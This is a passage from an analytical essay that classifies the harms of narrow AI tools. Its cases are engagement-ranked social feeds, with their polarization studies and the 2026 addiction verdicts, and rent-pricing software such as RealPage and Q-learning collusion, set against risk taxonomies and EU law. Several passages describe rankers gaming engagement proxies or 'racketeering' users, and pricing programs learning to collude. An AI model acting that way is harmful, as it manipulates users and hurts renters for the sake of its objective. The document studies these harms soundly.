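This makes the second ranker much closer to an agent. It gives up minutes today to get more later, and its choices depend on one another, which is long-term planning in Chan and colleagues' sense. It can do this without a theory of Maya's mind. *TASRA* points out that even learning methods with no internal model of the world can control hidden features of their surroundings. *TASRA* calls it "racketeering" when a system rewarded for engagement learns to create new problems for its users so that they rely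 on it more. The assistance game, one of Critch and Russell's remedies, is of limited use here because its simplest form doesn't address technology that changes the preferences it is supposed to serve.

A ranker that scores each item once can also shift people's tastes. If Maya happens to watch one conspiracy video to the end, the ranker will predict more minutes for the next one and move it up. The change in Maya is a side effect, because this ranker would pick the same video even if changing her did not increase its reward, whereas a ranker trained on long-term reward might not.

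A company's testing can blur this distinction. Milli and colleagues say that platforms use A/B tests to find the ranking algorithms that best keep users coming back. A company that tries a hundred sets of weights and keeps the one that brings users back most may end up with much the same feed as reinforcement learning would produce, even though no ranker in the test predicted anything beyond Maya's next click.

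### What engagement ranking selects

Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's algorithm in February 2023 with 806 American users. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

The political tweets that the algorithm selected were modestly more partisan and more hostile to the other side than the recent tweets (by 0.24 standard deviations on both measures), and they expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations). People felt slightly worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's selection than after reading the recent tweets.

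The audit also tested engagement as a proxy for what people say they want, by asking them whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. They liked the algorithm's choices very slightly better overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but liked its political tweets less (by 0.18). Engagement was therefore a tolerable proxy in general but a poor one for political tweets. Even so, Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform.

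An obvious remedy is to rank by what people say they want. When the researchers did this with each person's roughly twenty tweets, the top ten became less angry and less partisan. Most of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents remained about as common. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets largely avoided this problem, but the test was small because each person had only about twenty tweets to rank.

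The audit covered a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. It shows what the algorithm selected, but not whether people who felt worse about a political opponent after reading a tweet continued to feel that way.

### Experiments that changed the feed

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. The results were published in 2023. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) summarizes them, reporting that users engaged less and saw substantially different political content, but their polarization and political attitudes did not detectably change.

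Gauthier and colleagues suspected that the feed people start with matters. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X (formerly Twitter) to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the ranked one, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

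| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Up 0.14 standard deviations | No significant change |
| Policy priorities | 0.11 more conservative | No significant change |
| Criminal investigations of Donald Trump | 0.08 more opposed | No significant change |
| War in Ukraine | 0.12 more pro-Kremlin | No significant change |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | No significant change | No significant change |
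| Well-being | No significant change | No significant change |

These effects are small but not trivial. About 25 percent of the people who switched to the ranked feed called the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological one.

The asymmetry probably arose because the ranked feed led people to follow new accounts, especially those of conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after the algorithm was switched off. Among users who had started on the chronological feed, those who spent the experiment on the ranked one ended up with about 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feed. If the same thing happened on Facebook, switching off the algorithm in 2020 came too late to undo its effects.

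This explanation is plausible but unproven. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated than the rest. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but the groups may also have differed in personality. The conservative direction of the shift may also be peculiar to X in 2023. It is worrying that a ranking system can change people's opinions without their asking for it, and that turning it off may not change them back, though a shift in either political direction isn't a harm in itself.

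In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) left X's algorithm running and changed only the position or number of hostile political posts. They recruited 1,256 users in the summer of 2024. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as support for undemocratic practices or dislike of the other party. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile. One experiment moved these posts far down the feed, and a parallel experiment added more of them at random positions.

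After a week, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party's supporters 2.11 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than a control group did, while people who saw more rated them 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers compare each change to roughly three years of the long-term trend in American polarization. But the estimates are imprecise (the warming could plausibly be from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees). The final survey came a day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

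The two experiments made very different changes, which may explain why hostile posts affected feelings towards the other party and X's whole algorithm did not. Piccardi and colleagues cut people's exposure to hostile posts by 91 percent. A chronological feed still contains plenty of them, because the accounts people follow write them too. Changing what the ranker rewards is therefore probably a better way to reduce hostility than switching it off.

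All these experiments changed the feeds of some individuals while everyone else carried on as before, a limitation that Milli and colleagues raise about the Meta study. If politicians and activists have learned to write angrier posts because of engagement ranking, those posts also appear in chronological feeds, and comparing the two kinds of feed will miss that part of the harm. Experiments in which people left a platform avoid some of this problem. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarization, but that result concerns the whole product, including friends' posts and groups, not just the ranking.

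There is good evidence that Twitter's ranking favoured angry political posts, and fairly good evidence that seeing fewer hostile posts makes people feel slightly warmer towards political opponents for a while. It is unknown whether engagement ranking has made whole countries more polarized.

### Well-being and the 2026 verdicts

The experiments found little lasting effect on adults' well-being. In Piccardi and colleagues' study, people who saw more hostile posts reported feeling about five points angrier and four points sadder on a 100-point scale while scrolling, but the difference had disappeared by the final survey. Readers in the Twitter audit felt more anger, sadness and anxiety after the algorithm's tweets, but also more happiness. These results don't establish how years of use affect children.

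In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided the case of a 20-year-old woman who said that using social media as a child had addicted her and worsened her mental health. The jury found that Meta and YouTube were negligent in the design or operation of their platforms, that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in harming her, and that both had acted with malice (Fortune, 2026). Good Morning America reported that ten jurors sided with her on every question and two with the companies, and that the jury held Meta responsible for 70 percent of the damages. The damages totaled $6 million, half of it punitive, according to Mealey's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). Meta appealed in July.

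The verdict is weak evidence about ranking because it concerns one person and the design of entire platforms, of which the ranking formula is only a part. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million the day before, but that verdict is even less relevant. State investigators built that case by posing as children and recording the sexual solicitations they received, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*.

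Later cases ended without a verdict. In August, Meta agreed to add stronger protections for children and pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The Guardian's *Meta settles major US trial over teen social media addiction* (2026) gives the sum as "up to" $17 billion. In October, Meta settled with another teenager mid-trial, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). A company may settle because it expects to lose or because trials are expensive and embarrassing, so the settlements don't show what caused the harm.

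### One ranker in two categories

Hendrycks and colleagues discuss recommendation algorithms in two risk categories, AI race and rogue AIs. Under AI race, they describe a "survival of the most addictive", in which platforms keep whatever hooks users, and those that refuse lose influence or go out of business. Under rogue AIs, they give the same kind of algorithm as an example of proxy gaming, because it optimizes for time on the platform and often selects "enraging, exaggerated, and addictive content".

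The categories can overlap because Hendrycks and colleagues expect their sources of risk to interact. Here they have identified two real causes of harm: the ranker selects posts using a bad proxy, engagement, and competition determines which rankers survive. Either can do damage without the other. A monopoly that sells advertising would still earn more if people stayed longer, so it could use the same proxy without any competitors. A company that found a much better proxy might lose its users to a competitor with a more gripping feed.

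The two causes also need different remedies. Engineers at one company can fix a proxy, but if the company would lose users by doing so, a regulator may have to impose the fix on every platform at once.

Switching to a chronological feed seems likely to cost a platform revenue, since it reduced engagement in the Meta experiment. Ranking hostile posts lower may cost little, since Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on how often people visited X, how long they stayed, or how often they liked and reposted things. If that result holds up, a platform can't easily cite competition as a reason to leave hostile posts at the top. Still, the reposting and liking rates fell slightly, and a loss too small for a week-long study to detect could cost a large platform a lot of money.

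The label "rogue AIs" is the weak point. A ranker that scores each post once doesn't pursue goals against anyone's interests, and neither did the health-care program. A ranker trained to change its users comes considerably closer, because it would make Maya suspicious as a way to get more minutes. Even so, it can only reorder posts, and the company can turn it off. Hendrycks and colleagues don't distinguish between the two kinds of ranker, though only the second kind supports their argument about loss of control.

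They also say that people sometimes develop extreme or conspiratorial beliefs after a platform repeatedly suggests certain content. That may well happen, but Milli and colleagues cite studies in which YouTube viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other websites. Some people go looking for such material, and neither category covers that cause.

### What the company knew

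Critch and Russell's email helper and X-corp's A/B testing system work in nearly the same way, since both attract more use by making life harder for their users. They fall into different categories because the companies differ in what they know. The email company finds out about the harm only years later, so the harm is "worse than expected" (Type 3), while X-corp carries on despite its employees' complaints, which is "willful indifference" (Type 4).

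Going by the Los Angeles verdict, the harm to the plaintiff is closer to X-corp's. According to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), the jury concluded that the companies had deliberately built their apps to be addictive, and that executives knew this and failed to protect the youngest users. According to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), Meta is contesting the finding that it designed platforms to hook young users "without concern for their well-being", which is close to a definition of willful indifference.

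However, the word "deliberately" makes the decision tree hard to apply. The tree's fourth question is whether the creators intend to harm anyone. If addiction is itself a harm, a company that sets out to addict children intends harm, and since it isn't a state, it falls under Type 5, "criminal weaponization". This seems wrong for a company that wants advertising revenue and would be just as happy if heavy use harmed nobody. Type 4 is the more sensible label, but the tree doesn't specify whether harming people as a means to profit counts as intending to harm them.

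Researchers who worked with Meta couldn't detect an effect of its feeds on polarization in 2020, so it is hard to argue that the company must have expected one. If feeds turn out to have polarized whole countries, that harm would probably be Type 3, at least for the years before better evidence appeared. The same ranker could therefore cause harms of two types, which is reasonable because the company may have known about one harm and not the other.

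Critch and Russell suggest that technology companies with many users should keep accounts of how they affect those users' well-being. Such records would help with both types, since they might reveal an unexpected harm early and would make it hard for a company to claim later that it hadn't known. In the X-corp story, outside auditors fail because they can't decipher the system. The plaintiff's lawyers in Los Angeles had more success by focusing on how the companies designed their services rather than on the content people saw. A jury could judge the design without deciphering a ranking model.

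### Testing for a loss of resilience

Among today's narrow tools, feed ranking best supports the accumulative hypothesis. A feed directly affects which sources people follow and how they feel about their fellow citizens, and does so for much of the population at once, whereas a biased health-care score can weaken society only indirectly, for instance by reducing trust in doctors. Kasirzadeh includes recommender systems in the MISTER scenario, where AI assistants embedded in them adjust their influence to each person's reactions. Current rankers could start the process more simply. A change in ranking weights would be the initial disturbance, which would spread as people follow new accounts and compound if writers learn what the ranking promotes and produce more of it.

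The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues is the most relevant evidence. Small disruptions accumulate only if their effects outlast their causes, and people in the experiment kept following their new accounts after the cause was gone. But an effect can last without making society weaker. A voter who has come to care more about inflation than about health care is just as able to cope with a blackout or a disputed election. Hostility between parties, which is closer to what Kasirzadeh worries about, didn't change.

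The other experiment did find a change in hostility, but the change can't continue at the same rate. If feelings towards the other party cooled by 2.48 degrees every week, they would fall by more than the full 100-degree scale within a year. The effect must level off at some point, but a week-long experiment can't show how large it would be by then.

Evidence of declining resilience would have to measure recovery. Trust can be low but stable, or high but brittle, so its level in a single survey says little about how a society would handle a crisis. Researchers who study tipping points often look for slower recovery from small shocks as an early warning. In the simplest model:

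$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t$$

Here x_t could be how far trust in elections remains below its usual level t weeks after a shock, such as a false rumour about stolen ballots. After four weeks, about 6 percent of the damage remains if a is 0.5, and about 66 percent if a is 0.9. At 0.9, another rumour may well arrive before people have got over the first. If a is 1, trust never recovers and the damage from each shock adds to the damage from earlier ones.

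Pollsters could ask the same questions every week for many years and estimate *a* after each similar shock. A steady rise in *a* would be a warning sign. If *a* stayed flat for a decade while people spent more and more time on ranked feeds, that would count against the hypothesis, at least as it applies to trust in elections.

Slower recovery of trust wouldn't by itself show that rankers were responsible, because economic trouble or dishonest politicians could also cause it. To isolate the rankers' contribution, a platform would have to vary its ranking across whole communities, preferably ones whose members mostly read each other's posts. Some communities would keep the engagement-based feed for a year or two, and others would get one that ranked hostile posts lower. If trust recovered faster in the second group, the difference would include the effect of any change in what people write,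 which experiments on individuals don't measure.

Such a study would need the platform's cooperation or a regulator's order, and enough comparable shocks during the trial. Even a clear result would leave Kasirzadeh's threshold unknown. A rise in *a* from 0.5 to 0.6 would mean that society recovers more slowly, but *a* might never rise further.

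## Pricing software used by competing sellers

Pricing software can do damage while maximizing what its users want, which is revenue, whereas a feed ranker does damage partly because engagement is a poor proxy for what its users want. In August 2024, the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that it helped competing landlords coordinate their prices. On the government's account, the software worked as intended for its customers, who were ordinary businesses, and harmed renters, who were not its customers.

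### Why two landlords gain by following one tool

Competing sellers can each give the same vendor their private data and receive a recommended price. If most of them stay close to the recommendations, the vendor can strongly influence prices across the market.

Suppose Ana and Ben own similar buildings on the same street, with 100 apartments each. Each can charge $1,500 or $1,600 a month per apartment, and their costs are the same either way.

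| Ana's rent | Ben's rent | Ana's tenants | Ben's tenants | Ana's revenue | Ben's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $1,500 | 90 | 90 | $135,000 | $135,000 |
| $1,500 | $1,600 | 98 | 79 | $147,000 | $126,400 |
| $1,600 | $1,500 | 79 | 98 | $126,400 | $147,000 |
| $1,600 | $1,600 | 87 | 87 | $139,200 | $139,200 |

If the two landlords set rents separately, both charge $1,500 a month, because each earns more at that rent whatever the other charges. If both follow a tool that recommends $1,600, each earns $4,200 more a month, despite having three more empty apartments. The 174 remaining tenants each pay an extra $100 a month, and six households have to look for housing elsewhere.

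What the tool recommends depends on its objective. If π is revenue and p is rent, a tool that works for Ana alone solves the first of these problems, and a tool that works for both landlords solves the second:

$$\max_{p_A}\; \pi_A(p_A, p_B) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_{p_A,\,p_B}\; \left[\pi_A(p_A, p_B) + \pi_B(p_A, p_B)\right]$$

The first tool treats Ben's rent as fixed, while the second sets it. Both are narrow optimizers, and the second needs no more autonomy than the first.

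Ana could still ignore the recommendation and undercut Ben, earning an extra $7,800 in the first month. But if Ben lowers his rent too a month later, she then earns $4,200 a month less than if she had stayed at $1,600, and by the end of the third month she is worse off overall. If Ben took a year to react, the cut would be very profitable. Software that responds quickly to price cuts can therefore keep prices high by making undercutting unprofitable.

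### What RealPage's customers received

The government's amended complaint, published in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2026), mainly concerns two products, YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management. Landlords used them for about 3 million apartments. The software drew on private data from more than 16 million apartments, including renewals, future vacancies and the rents in signed leases. Each night it forecast a building's vacancies and applications, compared the building with its competitors and recommended a rent for each type of apartment.

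Some of the alleged features did more than forecast rents. The software calculated a range of rents from competitors' leases and could recommend a rent above that range, but never below it. If every landlord in a neighbourhood followed such advice, the lowest rent could rise but could hardly fall. Managers could accept many recommendations at once but had to justify each rejection in writing, and a RealPage adviser who disagreed with a rejection could take the matter to the manager's superior.

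It is less clear how closely landlords followed the advice. RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final rent was within 1 percent of it, and by that measure landlords accepted between 40 and 50 percent of recommendations for new leases from 2017 to mid-2023. The government points out that more than 85 percent of final rents were within 5 percent of the recommendation. That is weak evidence that landlords followed the advice, because 5 percent of a $2,000 rent is $100, and economists estimate that the software's total effect on rents was smaller than that. The software still had some influence when a landlord rejected a recommendation, because it also used competitors' data to adjust the prices of individual apartments afterwards.

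### Programs that learn high prices separately

Prices can also rise when sellers use separate programs that share no vendor or private data. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put simple pricing programs into a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a kind of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate, Q(s, a), of how profitable it is to charge price a in situation s. After each period, a program updates its estimate:

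$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here π is the profit the program just made, s′ is the new situation, α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much future profit counts. In the main version, two programs chose among 15 prices and stored only the previous period's prices. At first they tried prices at random, then gradually settled on those that had worked best.

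The programs earned 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made, without communicating or being told to collude. When one of them cut its price, the other responded with a temporary price war, after which both gradually returned to high prices. The threat of a price war mattered only to programs that gave weight to future profits. When Calvano and colleagues lowered that weight, δ, from 0.95 to 0.35, the share of the cartel's extra profit fell to 16 percent.

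The simulation's weak point is how slowly the programs learned. With typical settings, they needed about 850,000 periods to stabilize, or more than 2,300 years at one price a day. Prices began to rise much earlier, and real pricing software could learn faster. The simulation shows that collusion can emerge, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

These programs are closer to agents than RealPage's software is, because they set prices themselves, period after period, and give up profit now to make more later. But collusive prices may not require such foresight. In *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, Cho and Williams (2024) describe a model in which two short-sighted firms choose and update their algorithms independently, and prices still repeatedly rise to collusive levels. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that Q-learning firms can also get stuck at high prices forever without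 sharing data. According to the paper, a regulator who looks only for punishments, such as the price wars in the simulation, could miss such cases.

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied pricing software at German petrol stations. They couldn't see which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Most of these changes came around the time the software became widely available in 2017. Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, so the researchers used adoption across a station's brand to predict whether the station would adopt. They found that margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted.

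In an earlier summary with the same title, Clark and Ershov (2023) put the average increase at about 15 percent, and at almost 40 percent in the small markets where every station had adopted pricing software. Monopolists' margins should also have risen if the software only predicted demand better, but they did not, so weaker competition is the more likely explanation. Stations in fully automated markets also became quicker to match a rival's price cut, as Ben did in the example. But nobody knows whether competing stations used the same software, so the study doesn't show whether a shared vendor or separate learning caused the increase.

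### What the software cost renters

The main estimates for American rents differ considerably. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimated that coordination cost renters in the affected apartments $70 a month, or 4 percent of their rent. Axios' *Landlords' expensive software drives up cost for Richmond renters* (2025) reported that this came to $3.8 billion nationwide in a year, and quoted RealPage's reply that the report was "riddled with flawed assumptions." The council assumed that rents reflected coordination and estimated what the coordination cost, so its figure isn't evidence that coordination took place.

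*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) tested for it using rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019. The paper compared a model in which landlords maximize their own profits with one in which users of the same software maximize their joint profits, the same two objectives as in the example of Ana and Ben. The joint-profit model fitted the data better, with an average rent increase of $25 a month across 4.2 million apartments, or about $1.3 billion a year. Slides on the same study (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) give $53 a month instead, so the size of the effect is still very uncertain. The slides also report evidence of coordination among users of the same software but not between users of different software, which supports the idea that the shared tool matters.

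The slides also caution that this is "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing." A model can fit best without describing what anyone agreed to do. The same study found that software made rents respond more to market conditions, lowering them in downturns and raising them in recoveries. Some of the effect could therefore come from better information, as *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) points out. Landlords who learn that demand is strong may raise their rents even if each is still competing. A PYMNTS article argues that the fixed number of apartments also limits what landlords can gain from coordination, which might explain why the estimates are small. Presumably the owner of a nearly full building has little room for a competitor's tenants, and so has less reason to undercut anyone.

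The evidence that shared software raised rents is fairly good, but the evidence on the size of the increase is poor. Even an extra $25 a month across millions of homes is widespread enough to count as a societal-scale harm under Critch and Russell's definition.

### A settlement without an admission

The case against RealPage was settled before trial. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out the terms of the November 2025 settlement. With narrow exceptions, RealPage may no longer use competitors' private data to calculate a rent. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. Recommended rents must be able to fall below the range by the same percentage as they can rise above it, and RealPage can't reward landlords for accepting them. A monitor will check compliance for three years. A federal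 judge approved the settlement in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*.

RealPage denied any wrongdoing, paid no penalty to the federal government and said it had begun making the changes more than a year earlier. It argues that landlords make independent decisions and that its use of private data lowered rents. Signed rents are often lower than advertised ones, so a program that uses lease data might recommend lower rents than one that uses only advertisements. That is plausible for some buildings, and the finding about downturns gives it a little support. But it doesn't explain why the joint-profit model fitted the data better, or why the software would need a firmer floor than ceiling.

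Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters': Trump DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Case With RealPage* (2025) quotes a critic who said the settlement "gives a green light to algorithmic price-fixing." Renters' lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators went further financially. In October 2026, a court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. Several states are still pursuing RealPage and have told the federal court that the government's settlement doesn't resolve their claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

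### Neither malicious use nor a race

Malicious use, in the four-source scheme, requires an intention to cause harm. Landlords who raise rents aren't trying to hurt anyone, but the renter's loss isn't quite a side effect either, because the extra $100 a landlord wants is the same $100 her tenant loses. If wanting that money were enough for malice, every shop that raised its prices would be malicious. Separating an ordinary price rise from a wrongful one requires knowing whether the sellers were still competing, and the definition of malicious use doesn't include that test. The category's main remedies, such as restricting access to dangerous models, would also do little about software that can be harmless when one landlord uses it alone.

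The AI race category fits even less well, because a race leaves all the competitors worse off. Ana and Ben are both better off when they follow the tool, and the losses fall on their tenants, whose rents competition had kept at $1,500. The case does resemble a race in that the landlords are competitors and some felt pressure to adopt the software. In RealPage's promotional material, one customer described getting "chills" at the thought of being without YieldStar while others used it.

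The remedies are also opposites. Hendrycks and colleagues want competitors in an AI race to coordinate so that none has to compromise on safety. Among landlords, coordination is the harm, and the remedy is to make them compete again. A regulator who treated every harm among competing firms as a race would choose the wrong remedy for landlords.

When pricing software raises rents, the conflict is between the landlords who use it and the tenants who pay. The increase isn't an organizational risk, because that category covers accidents and the landlords wanted higher rents. The software isn't a rogue AI either, since it only recommends rents and doesn't pursue goals. It also isn't gaming a proxy, because revenue is what landlords care about, and a better measure of their wishes would make the problem worse.

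The harm also falls outside Kasirzadeh's paths, unless higher rents make society less able to survive a shock. No one has shown that paying an extra $25 or $70 a month has that effect.

### Whether landlords with one vendor are "unified"

The accountability taxonomy handles this case better. RealPage is a single company, so it seems to count as a unified creator, even though the harm requires many landlords. If the company believed that its software lowered rents, the harm is Type 3, "worse than expected". If it expected to push rents above the competitive level and carried on, the harm fits most naturally under Type 4, "willful indifference". As with addictive feeds, though, a strict reader might say that a company that sells software to raise prices intends the harm, which would make it Type 5, "criminal weaponization".

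The tree has no question about lawful users, but holding the landlords accountable as well would require deciding whether they were unified. Critch and Russell's examples of unified groups range from a company, whose managers can give orders, to a social movement, which may have little more than a shared aim. According to the Department of Justice, each landlord made an individual agreement with RealPage but knew that competitors used the same software, and some welcomed this. That makes the landlords more unified than unconnected people who use the same product, but less unified than a cartel whose members agree with each other directly.

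A more useful test is who could stop the harm alone. If the vendor in the example switched from the joint objective to separate ones, the recommended rent would drop to $1,500 without Ana and Ben having to agree. If one landlord out of fifty cancelled the software, the other 49 would keep using it. When a vendor chooses the objective for everyone, it is reasonable to treat the arrangement as unified and hold the vendor primarily accountable, but responsibility is diffuse if the vendor only passes on information and each seller decides how to use it.

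RealPage's case has elements of both. The line between creator and user is also unclear, because five of the six landlords in the government's suit had tested AI Revenue Management before its release and given RealPage feedback on the design. If competing petrol stations bought their software from different vendors, no unified group created the combination of programs, and the harm would be Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility". If they all bought from one vendor, it would probably be Type 2 or Type 3. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of pricing software in petrol retailing, which would show whether competing stations share a vendor.

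### Agreement, and prices that rise without it

American antitrust law forbids agreements that restrain trade, so a court has to examine the relationship between the sellers. None of the three taxonomies considers that relationship, so a landlord who uses pricing software alone can be classified the same way as fifty who use it together, but that difference is decisive under antitrust law. The law also doesn't require a malfunction or a wish to hurt anyone, and it counts renters' losses as a harm even though renters aren't the vendor's customers.

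A shared vendor fits this law reasonably well. Lawyers call it a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement when competitors (the spokes) coordinate through a third party (the hub). It is hard to prove that the spokes agreed to anything with one another when all they signed was a software licence. The government had more to rely on in RealPage's case, because it alleged that landlords also talked directly, with managers phoning competitors about rents and executives exchanging plans for renewals. Landlords who coordinated only through the software would have left much less evidence.

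A New York law that took effect in December 2025 prohibits landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents with software that combines several landlords' data and recommends prices. A prosecutor can therefore cite the use of the software instead of a conversation between landlords. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers all industries but is closer to traditional antitrust law. It prohibits using a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing others to adopt the algorithm's prices.

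Pricing programs that learn separately are a harder problem. Clark and Ershov say that a firm that adopts pricing software on its own would not break competition law in most jurisdictions, even if its program and its competitors' programs arrived at the prices a cartel would choose. Restricting private data wouldn't solve this either, because German petrol stations have to publish their prices, and those public data were enough for their margins to rise. The accountability taxonomy classifies this kind of harm as "diffusion of responsibility", but that doesn't help a regulator find anyone to sue when no one in particular decided that prices should be high.

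Regulators could examine the programs instead of looking for an agreement. Clark and Ershov suggest running a program in simulated markets to see whether it punishes competitors for cutting prices. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) proposes a test that uses data on a program's past behavior, and would apply it both to programs from a shared vendor and to those that individual sellers adopt. Either approach would give the seller or vendor a rule to follow before any harm occurred. Deciding what a program may do is hard, because honest shops also match competitors' price cuts to keep their customers.

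## Schemes that cover only general-purpose AI

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, one of the most prominent surveys of AI risk, covers only general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do many kinds of task (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Because this limit applies before any sorting begins, the report excludes RealPage's rent software, regardless of how much it cost renters or how well it would fit the categories. Other schemes include narrow tools because they sort by how people use a system or by what caused the harm.

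### Why the Safety Report leaves narrow tools out

Governments launched the International AI Safety Report series after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where they declared that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI. Bengio and colleagues therefore concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most capable general-purpose systems. They argue that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" about these risks. Acting too early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed, so a careful summary of the science is most useful where evidence is scarce. They expect other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, to cover broader concerns such as fairness and privacy. The 2025 edition still discussed bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage.

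These are sensible reasons for leaving out harms that researchers already understand, but weaker reasons for leaving out narrow tools, because the evidence dilemma applies to those tools too. For example, governments have to decide what to do about engagement ranking even though nobody knows whether it has polarized whole countries.

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, much like the older division into misuse, accidents and structural risks. Malfunctions include unreliable answers and loss of control, and systemic risks include lost jobs and weakened human judgement. They call these categories neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, so they claim much less for their scheme than Critch and Russell do for theirs.

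Most of these narrow tools would fit the scheme's categories if its scope were not limited to general-purpose AI. An attack with a molecule generator would be malicious use. The health-care score would be hard to class as a malfunction, because Bengio and colleagues call a system reliable if it functions as its developer or user intended, and the score did predict costs. But it would fit well under systemic risks, because the harm came from many hospitals using the same kind of score. Feed ranking and rent software would fit there too.

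### How biological tools get in

Bengio and colleagues make an exception for some scientific software, counting models that predict the structure of many kinds of biological molecule, such as AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose AI because scientists can adapt them to other tasks. For example, a model that learned to predict the shapes of proteins can also help predict how proteins interact or where a small molecule will attach. "General" here means useful for many tasks within one science. By that standard, the drug-discovery program at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals is a borderline case, since chemists can use it to look for drugs for many diseases.

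Schemes limited to general-purpose AI also cover specialized tools when a general-purpose agent operates them, so the same tool can be covered or not depending on who or what is running it.

Some tools appear without either justification. Bengio and colleagues discuss "narrower chemical and biological tools", including the 2022 experiment with toxic molecules, although these fall outside their stated scope. The inconsistency is reasonable because a reader worried about chemical weapons needs to know about such software. In practice, the report covers general-purpose AI and a few narrow tools that might help somebody kill a great many people, but not narrow tools such as trading programs or patient scores.

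### Two parts of European law

The European Union's AI Act treats general-purpose models separately from particular uses of AI. Companies that provide these models can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code's safety chapter covers only the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is one of these if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, far more than any program in the five cases would need.

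The Code names four systemic risks that companies must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Companies also have to look for other systemic risks. But the EU AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, so a narrow tool cannot pose one. A simple program that crashed every stock market in Europe would not meet this definition, though financial regulators would probably say it posed a systemic risk.

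The Act's list of high-risk systems, by contrast, is organized by use. It covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and courts and elections. Software that ranks job applicants is on the list whether it is a large language model or a small statistical model.

Even the Act covers a tool only if it meets the definition of AI, which leaves out software that only follows rules people wrote. The pipe program awards points using a formula that people wrote, so it probably isn't AI under the Act, even though water supply is one of the listed areas. A version that learned from past bursts how much weight to give a pipe's age might qualify, if it counted as a safety component. The Act also exempts some listed systems that perform only a "narrow procedural task", but never those that profile people.

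The five kinds of tool would fare quite differently in Europe:

| Tool | On the high-risk list? | Other European rules |
|---|---|---|
| Molecule generator | No, and the Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research | Weapons bans, which say little about design software |
| Program that sells futures | No | Trading firms must test their algorithms and limit their orders |
| Care-management score | Probably, if a public health service uses it to decide who gets care | Laws against discrimination |
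| Feed ranker | No, unless its purpose is to influence votes | The largest platforms must assess the risks of their recommender systems |
| Rent-pricing software | No | Competition law |

The list can therefore include narrow tools, but it covers only one of these five. It contains the uses that lawmakers thought of, and the European Commission can add more.

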